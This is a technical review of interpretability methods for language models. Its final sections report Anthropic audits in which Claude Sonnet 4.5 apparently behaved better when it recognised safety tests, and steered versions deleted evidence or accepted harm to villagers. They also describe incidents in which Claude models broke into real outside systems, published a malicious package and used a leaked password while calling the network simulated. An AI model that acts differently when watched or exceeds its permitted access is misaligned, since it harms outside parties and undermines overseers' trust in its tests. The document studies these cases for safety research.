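The "inverse" is the recovery when the weight is restored only where the rule is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If the loss is 2.01 with the weight restored only where the rule is true, the recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.08 with the weight restored only where the rule is false, the inverse is 0.2. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse, so a rule's score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, here 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and was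 true for no more than half of the tokens.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
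| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense, varied text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they learned from the same stories. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably interpretable weights, though these were still fewer than one in ten of its weights. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

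Single weights can show detail that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the Python model is active on numbers, but some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. However, the rules show only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also cannot express conditions such as "inside an open string", which is the kind of context the quotation-mark circuit depends on.

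Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of limiting the weights, can also make a model's parts easier to understand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active on each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right token at least 95% of its original probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

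Because this model's active neurons are known, it can also be used to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared what each learned with the directions in which the layer's neurons write. The average cosine similarity of the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This favours transcoders, which are used in attribution graphs, although the transcoder recovered the model's own neurons only approximately.

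### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model's weights break up these blocks. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out building or fully explaining a frontier model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train new models a drawback, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

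The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model to learn about the dense one, and connected the two with "bridges". At each attention and MLP block, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training makes these translations accurate. It also pushes the outputs of hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, towards those of the dense model.

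An edit then starts with one readable node in the sparse model. If the node's activity at token $t$ is $a_t$ on the actual prompt and $a'_t$ on a contrasting prompt, the researchers add

$$\Delta h_t = s\,(a'_t - a_t)\,g$$

to the dense model's activity. Here $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the node, and $s$ sets the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1.

They tried this on a four-layer dense model. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they moved a node for the type of quotation mark towards its value for a single-quoted string, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they changed a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

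These two edits show that directions found in the sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the dense model connects its parts in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take less compute than covering everything a frontier model can do.

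### Making attention sparse after training

Retraining an existing model is cheaper than training a sparse one from the start. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention only. They gave every link between two tokens in a head a gate, which is open with a probability that depends on the head's query $q_i$ and key $k_j$:

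$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A closed gate stops the head from copying anything across that link. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss on ordinary text below a chosen limit. It adjusts the pressure to close gates whenever the loss approaches that limit.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, while their losses rose only slightly. Each run took one or two weeks on a single graphics processor. On the tasks tested, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links, to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In one copying example, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61.

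Sparse attention also makes it easier to see how attention connects the features in an attribution graph. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the graph for GPT-2 has an edge from features for "large" to the answer "small". In the sparse version of the model, five heads carry 80% of this influence, compared with more than forty in the original.

### Circuit Condensation

Draye and colleagues make attention sparse for everything a model does. In August 2026, Senthil Kumar published Circuit Condensation, which shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour. It freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

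1. Rank the remaining edges between heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG.
2. Remove the weakest 30%, replacing their values with values from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train the adapter so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Check new examples. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and prediction error on other text rises by no more than 5%.
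5. Otherwise, undo the round and try a cut half as large, down to 5% of the edges.

In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the frozen model at comparable accuracy. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller in the most extreme run. Running the same loop without training the adapter produced larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

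The next table gives the average reduction for each task and the median accuracy before and after removing edges from the adapted model.

| Task | Times smaller than EAP-IG | Intact | Circuit removed | Same number of random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 17.7 | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Repeated sequences | 18.2 | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 | 74% | 22% | 62% |
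| Python documentation | 2.7 | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Name completion and agreement offer only two answers, so 52% on name completion is about chance.

Of 96 runs, 19 ended with circuits of 13 edges or fewer, which were small enough to test every subset of their edges. This took 5,952 tests in total. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset that still did the task. Most of the others had one to three edges too many, but in the worst case the method kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. In a separate test of every pair of edges in 48 circuits, each circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

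These counts understate how much remains to be explained. An edge can lead to a whole MLP block, and the counts omit both the computation inside that block and the trained adapter. The largest condensed circuit still had 1,976 edges.

### Does the new graph describe the original model?

Retraining GPT-2 with sparse attention only partly preserves its original computation. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after retraining, and 40–50% were the same. The overlap in individual attention links was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They do not regard this as a failure, since they aimed to reorganise the computation, not preserve it.

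Senthil Kumar argues that a condensed circuit does describe the original model, and gives several checks:

- **Edges:** The larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges. A random set of edges contained 8% of them.
- **Answers:** The condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of new examples, by the median run.
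- **Errors:** The condensed circuit predicted which examples the original model would get wrong with a median score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A frozen circuit with the same number of edges scored 0.65. Only 11 combinations allowed this comparison, all on agreement or repeated sequences.

The overlap in edges is good evidence that condensation keeps routes the original model already used, though an edge may carry different information after retraining. The other two results are partly a product of the training, because the adapter learned to reproduce the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, while the frozen circuit received no such training. In the bracket experiment, by contrast, the researchers derived a new kind of error from the mechanism itself.

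A check on name completion suggests that the condensed circuit is a simplified version of the original. Senthil Kumar changed the signal that, according to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads pass on, and recorded how often the answer flipped as Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts. The answer flipped for 93% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2, so the condensed circuit fits the published algorithm better. The condensed circuit also lacks three of the eight backup heads, so anyone who used it to decide what to remove from the original model could miss parts that keep the behaviour going.

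A more direct approach is to rewrite the original weights in a sparser form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices,

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The method fits $AB$ to what the original matrix does on sample text, using less than 1% of the data that a transcoder needed for the same accuracy. At that accuracy, its circuits generally had fewer active edges than the transcoder's. Yan and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but mostly by replacing one matrix at a time. Small errors can add up across layers, so when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they also retrained the nonzero values.

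## Editing a small language model's weights by hand

Weight-sparse training produces some weights that people can interpret, but it requires training a new model. Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model and rewrites its weight matrices as sums of simpler matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a whole language model, then changed one of the simpler matrices by hand to alter the emoticons the model predicts.

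The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They left the token embeddings alone and decomposed the other 24 matrices, six in each layer.

### Rank-one parts

The decomposition of a weight matrix $W^l$ is

$$W^l = \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^{\top} + \Delta^l,$$

where $U_c^l$ and $V_c^l$ are vectors and $\Delta^l$ is whatever the sum leaves over. Each product $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It measures how strongly the incoming activity points along $V_c$ and writes that multiple of $U_c$. If the measurement is 2, the part adds $2U_c$ to the output. ROME, the method for rewriting single facts, also works with a rank-one matrix, but it adds a new one instead of looking for those already in the weights.

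A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so that overlapping features can each have their own. Countless sets of parts then add up to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them with four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights. The remainder $\Delta^l$ guarantees this, and training keeps it small.
- The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
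- Removing the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

To meet the second requirement, another network predicts a causal importance $g$ for every part at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training pushes these values down. The network's published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

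Rank one doesn't guarantee simplicity, because a single part can combine two unrelated jobs. Training therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which the model needs a part. If $s_c$ is that number, the penalty is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

The penalty is $50 \log_2 51 \approx 284$ for one part that the model needs on 50 tokens, and $2 \times 25 \log_2 26 \approx 235$ in total for two parts that it needs on 25 tokens each, so splitting the jobs between two parts lowers the penalty.

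The search started with 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 stayed in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one key part in layer 1 (counting from 0) responds to "it", and one value part responds to words such as "and" and "but". Parts in attention layers usually span several heads. In layer 1, a single query part and a single key part produce attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. A graph with whole heads as nodes would split this mechanism across several nodes.

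### Why any combination matters

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the third requirement by describing a worthless decomposition. For each text in the training data, it has a part that reproduces the model's output on that text and is labeled as needed only there. One last part makes the total equal the original weights. The model needs only one part per text, and removing all the unneeded parts at once still gives the original output. But this decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model, and it would fail on any new text.

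The lookup table fails when some of the unneeded parts stay in place, because parts made for other texts spoil the output of the part for the current text. A decomposition that still works whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed doesn't have this problem. If one set of parts explains one text and a second set explains another, the two sets together still give the right output on both.

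The stricter requirement also exposes pairs of parts whose effects cancel out. A search that removes everything at once could discard both parts. But removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed under this requirement.

### How the adversary chooses removals

Nobody can test every combination, so the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), samples them. Each part is multiplied by a mask

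$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Some samples use random values of $r_c$. For the others, an optimiser called the adversary looks for the most damaging values:

1. Run the model with the current masks and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output.
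2. Adjust the values of $r_c$ by gradient ascent to increase the divergence, keeping each between 0 and 1.
3. After a few such steps, adjust the parts and their importances to reduce the divergence.

Training with random removals alone is not enough. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, the adversary could later find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

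A test with an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. For example, if half of 1,000 idle parts each raise a logit by 0.01 and the other half each lower it by 0.01, their effects cancel, and it seems fair to call them all unneeded. But an adversary could raise the logit by 5 by removing only the 500 that lower it. To discourage such finely tuned removals, the researchers' main test makes the adversary use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find removals that do damage on many texts.

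### How robust the decomposition is

The table shows the divergence from the original model when the adversary takes more steps. With random removals, the divergence was about 0.24.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model. Every part the adversary altered had an importance below 1, so the importance labels are not reliable in the worst case, and the decomposition does not strictly meet its third requirement.

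How much this matters depends on what the decomposition is used for. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals someone might realistically make, but they don't know how much robustness is enough for separate explanations to be combined. A person editing one behaviour is unlikely to find a combination of removals that takes an optimiser hundreds of steps to find. That is less reassuring for someone who wants to show that a model contains no hidden mechanism for a behaviour.

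Even without an adversary, the decomposition loses some of the model's ability. Keeping only parts with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The parts also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the closest matches between whole parts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, a part is useful for describing the model but may not be the only correct unit.

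### Predicting "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the importances as far as they could while keeping "her" likely under random and adversarial removals. This left 150 parts, with two main routes:

- **From "princess":** Parts in the first MLP block pass on information about a female subject, and attention in the last layer copies it to "lost". Removing the attention output part on this route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
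- **From "lost":** Parts in two MLP blocks detect a verb and favour a pronoun as the next word.

They then repeated the search without random or adversarial removals, just scaling each part by its importance. The new search found only six parts, almost exactly the strongest ones on the two routes. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set.

| Parts in the graph | Others removed | Others removed at random | Others chosen by the adversary |
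|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts are enough to produce the answer, and they also work for "The lady lost". But they don't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words, so they explain only a fraction of the prediction. Both sets give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, a sign that removing parts changes the computation. The larger set is more robust but still incomplete, since the adversary can lower the probability to 0.443.

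A second example shows the same problem with direct removals. The model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with probability 0.547. Removing layer 1's attention output parts at "v" from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the graph made for this prediction leaves the probability near 1 if every other part is scaled by its importance. With the adversary, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

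The announcement post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, concludes that these results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. That doubt seems fair for claims that a small circuit is everything the model uses. It applies less to the weaker claim that a circuit is sufficient, which holds for the six parts.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

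The graphs of 150 and six parts are attribution graphs, like those made with transcoders. The edge from part $c'$ to part $c$ has the weight

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'},$$

where $a$ is a part's activation, meaning how strongly its input points along its read direction. The asterisk means that the gradient excludes routes through other parts.

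A computational graph would give the rule for computing each part's activation from earlier ones, so someone could use it to calculate the output. An attribution graph doesn't contain these rules, and different rules can produce the same edge weights. Suppose a part's activation is the product of two earlier activations, 2 and 3. Both edges then have a weight of 6. They would also have a weight of 6 if the activation were 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. But setting the second activation to 0 makes the result 0 under the first rule and 6 under the second.

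Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe their explanations as incomplete. The missing rules are fairly simple for matrices that read directly from the residual stream, where the inputs mostly add up. They are more complicated for matrices that come after the neurons of an MLP block or after attention, where many parts can interact. In a rough measurement of the first MLP block, most pairs of parts interacted weakly, but the researchers regard this result as preliminary.

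### Making every emoticon look surprised

The hand edit was meant to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in ":o". Because colons also occur in ordinary text, the edit had to depend on whether the model was treating the colon as the start of an emoticon.

Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the second matrix of layer 2's MLP block that respond to the first character of emoticons and little else. They chose one, number 2359, kept its read direction $V_c$, and replaced its write direction $U_c$ with one that favours "o":

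$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) V_c^{\top}.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because this part's activation is negative on emoticons. For example, if the activation is −2 on the colon of an emoticon and $\alpha$ is 3, the new part writes $-3 \times -2 = 6$ units along $u_o$. If the activation is 0 on the colon in "Note:", the part writes nothing.

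The edited model's predictions shifted towards "o" after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, the researchers calculated the divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's first character, and on tokens throughout the dataset where the model did not need part 2359.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" while changing the surrounding text as little as possible. Adapters trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons, but a worse one across the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit in both cases.

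The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with enough examples worked better. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because the researchers used part 2359 to find the training examples. Without the decomposition, they would have had to find the emoticons another way. However, the test also depends on part 2359, since it measures success only where that part is active. It might not count an emoticon that the model handles with one of the other five parts.

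Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task with a few dedicated parts. They also used the first editing rule they tried. A rule that accounted for the remaining layer might cause fewer side effects. For now, the main advantage of the hand edit is that a person can see which input triggers it and what the edit writes.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later case study from a hackathon, used the parts to guide training instead of replacing it. It fine-tuned the same model through selected parts, and using only the one part described as exclusively about German improved the results. This is a single informal experiment, but it suggests that the descriptions can help in choosing what to train.

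### Tying weights to features

The announcement describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One obstacle is the compute it requires, which *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces by searching only for the parts of a model that process a chosen set of texts.

Another obstacle is that VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, which is a distant signal for an early matrix in a deep model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published a method in September that learns from activity inside the model. It links every rank-one part to one feature. At token $t$, part $c$ is on ($g_{t,c} = 1$) when its feature is active and off ($g_{t,c} = 0$) otherwise, and the parts together imitate the matrix's output $y_t$:

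$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^{\top} x_t)\, u_c.$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}_t$ and $y_t$. It also requires the features to reconstruct the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder would.

The method drops two of the four requirements. Its parts need not add up to the original weights, and training never tests whether they can be removed in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to a transcoder, which they treat as a related kind of decomposition, most of its scores got worse. They still think removal in any combination may be valuable, but leave the question for later work.

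Their measure of how localised an edit is uses a separate sparse autoencoder, trained on the output of the edited matrix. They choose one or more target features, subtract the parts with the largest estimated effect on them from the weights, and record the change $\Delta f_i$ in every feature. If $J$ is the set of targets, the score is

$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_j|}{\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_i|},$$

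with averages taken over tokens where a target is active. If the targets change by 2 in total and all other features by 38, the score is 0.05. They divide this by the score for removing the same number of random parts. A ratio above 1 means that choosing the parts helped. The table gives results for one matrix in each of three models.

| Model | Method | One target: localisation | One target: ratio | Target sets of 1 to 50: localisation | Target sets of 1 to 50: ratio |
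|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Linked to features | 0.040 | 3.1 | 0.022 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 small | Transcoder | 0.049 | 3.0 | 0.027 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 small | VPD | 0.017 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linked to features | 0.013 | 2.7 | 0.008 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Transcoder | 0.012 | 4.3 | 0.008 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | VPD | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Linked to features | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.044 | 11.1 |
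| Qwen-3-8B | Transcoder | 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.039 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | VPD | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.8 |

The ratios overstate how precise these edits are. Even the best localisation score, 0.053, means about 95% of the change was in features nobody meant to alter. In Qwen, the new method's ratio is far above the transcoder's, but their localisation scores are nearly equal. Most of the gap between the ratios comes from the random removals, which were much less localised with the new method.

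VPD did no better than random removal in any of the three models. This test puts VPD at a disadvantage because it counts every change in the matrix's output, while VPD is designed to preserve only the model's final predictions. But VPD also did badly on a test that does not involve editing. A judge model was given four texts that activate one part and one text that activates another, and was asked to pick the odd one out. With VPD, it succeeded 20% of the time in Gemma and 22% in Qwen, compared with 20% for random guessing. With the new method, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time. Cao and colleagues also tried VPD with stricter activity thresholds and with automatic adjustment of its sparsity, but the results in the larger models remained poor. This is evidence against the claim that VPD is ready for larger models, though its developers might have tuned it better.

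Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the name-completion circuit. Removing one query part and one key part from the weights of head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, strongly reduced its attention to the repeated name. The parts that feed this head include one for repeated names in head 3.0 and one for induction in head 5.5, consistent with the circuit found by hand. Some parts were too broad. In head 5.5, for example, the researchers found a key part for tokens that follow any name, but none for the token that follows "John".

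## Investigating misbehaviour in deployed models

Companies that release large models use internal evidence to check whether good test results can be trusted before a release, and to find out why a model did something harmful after an incident. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of both kinds of investigation. The researchers read or changed single directions in the models' activity, without using circuits or attribution graphs, and did much of the remaining work by editing the text the models saw.

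### A model that recognises tests

In 2025, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model that the company knew of. Anthropic did it because, as training went on, the model remarked more and more often during safety tests that it was being tested. Models rarely misbehave after writing this, so the good results might partly depend on the model recognising the tests. Discarding the responses that mention a test would not solve the problem if the model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

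To look for such recognition, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model. They then compared how active each feature was in an early snapshot and in the finished model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity increased most. One of these features makes the model more likely to produce words such as "fake" and "fraud". For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about testing. On ordinary documents, the activity of these features hardly changed.

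Some features had become less active, including one for menacing, mystical AI characters and one for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with stories about misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that part of the improvement in behaviour was genuine.

The researchers also compared models through their logits. If $\ell_{new}$ and $\ell_{old}$ are the logits of a new and an old model, they sampled text from

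$$\ell_{amplified} = \ell_{new} + \alpha(\ell_{new} - \ell_{old}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word with a logit of 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets a logit of 4, which exaggerates the difference between the models. When the old model was Claude Sonnet 4, the amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its response. In one scenario, the amplified model wrote that the situation seemed designed to put it under pressure, which Sonnet 4.5 had either not noticed or not mentioned.

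### Suppressing the recognition

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four they had singled out when comparing snapshots. The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, they subtracted the activity at the end of "The following is a real scenario." from the activity at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario."

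They then steered the model away from one direction $v$ at a time by changing the activity $h$ at every token to

$$h' = h - s\,v,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever a direction carries, but steering subtracts a fixed amount even where the direction was barely active. It can therefore push the model past neutral, towards treating the situation as real.

| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test, unmodified model | Misaligned actions, unmodified model | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
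|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 temptation prompts, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing most of them led to misaligned actions on 1–5% of the prompts or on none, and suppressing the most effective led to them on 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same size as the other features. This reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

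The control is less informative about the four directions that came from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those to a standard size. They also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects while keeping the text coherent. The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 attempts.

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan will soon expose this, but the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, and in the example Anthropic published it did so without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal. But the steered model didn't discuss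 whether it should delete the files, which is unusual, so the steering may simply have weakened its reasoning.

The researchers repeated the experiment in longer audits, in which another AI model invents a situation and plays it out over many turns. In one, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mine and learned that toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. Normally it recognised the scenario as a test and declined to take part. When the researchers suppressed its feature for fake or suspicious content, it kept production going and described the effects on the villagers' health as a manageable trade-off. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced at the same strength. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

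### What the audit established

The experiment shows that these directions can influence how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in tests. It does not show that the model would misbehave 8–9% of the time in real use, because real use does not involve steering at every token. A direction could also represent both recognition of tests and something closer to ethical restraint. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considers it unlikely because neither the pairs of prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad conduct.

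Recognising tests also does not explain all of the model's good behaviour. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than an unmodified Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11% of the temptation prompts and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. In some cases, steering raised the early Sonnet 4.5 snapshot's rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

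Steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the unmodified model makes little use of that direction, as the subspace illusions in GPT-2 showed. Anthropic therefore collected 1,000 responses from the early snapshot without steering, ten for each temptation prompt, and checked whether the four features predicted differences in behaviour. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features probably have some influence without steering, but they explain little of why one response is worse than another.

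Anthropic does not know how recognising a test leads to better behaviour. It suspects that recognition simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent, and it suggests using circuit-finding methods to learn more. A later system card has sections on the same kind of suppression experiment and on monitoring features to study cases where a model left out concerning information. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

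### Four break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Claude models did real damage while describing the real internet as part of a test, whereas the concern in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was that a model might behave well because it recognised a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, covers four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

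In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

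The revision is based mostly on behavioural evidence. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence as real when it saw it out of context, but not whether it had some internal sign of this during the incident.

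### Looking for unspoken doubt

Anthropic used two tools to look for such a sign. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a model's activity at one token into a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely the activity resembles the average activity that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

The researchers used the T-lens to look for words of uncertainty in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. They found a raised signal at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. They also applied the NLA to 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation. In 44 (19%), the NLA's text described something as real although the nearby reasoning did not. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the NLA's text described a real one.

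These signals are hard to interpret. An NLA can generate false statements, and Anthropic does not report how often it produces "real" on comparable text that gives the model no reason for doubt. The model was also reading output from real systems, so its activity could reflect how realistic that output looked, rather than a judgement that the whole environment was real.

The NLA's output also contained hints that the models were rationalising. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

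Researchers ran a similar test on an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system. They asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not but then continued anyway, and 10 of these answers had a stable signal of rationalisation. None of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped had the signal. However, the model said no and then stopped in only 15 answers to this question. At a rate of 10 in 210, the signal would appear in fewer than one of those 15 on average, so its absence is weak evidence of a difference.

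### Testing causes by editing the transcript

To get causal evidence, the researchers cut an incident's transcript at a chosen point, edited or added text, and had the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What the researchers added | What they measured | Without the addition | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | signs that the network was real | acted outside the test environment | about 45% | about 45% |
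| Mythos 5 | a reminder of the permitted targets, just before the action | stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | the same reminder, three turns earlier | stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Research model | a first line of reasoning saying the target was real | stopped within ten turns | 5.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the target was an established business | acted against the target | 69% | 67% |
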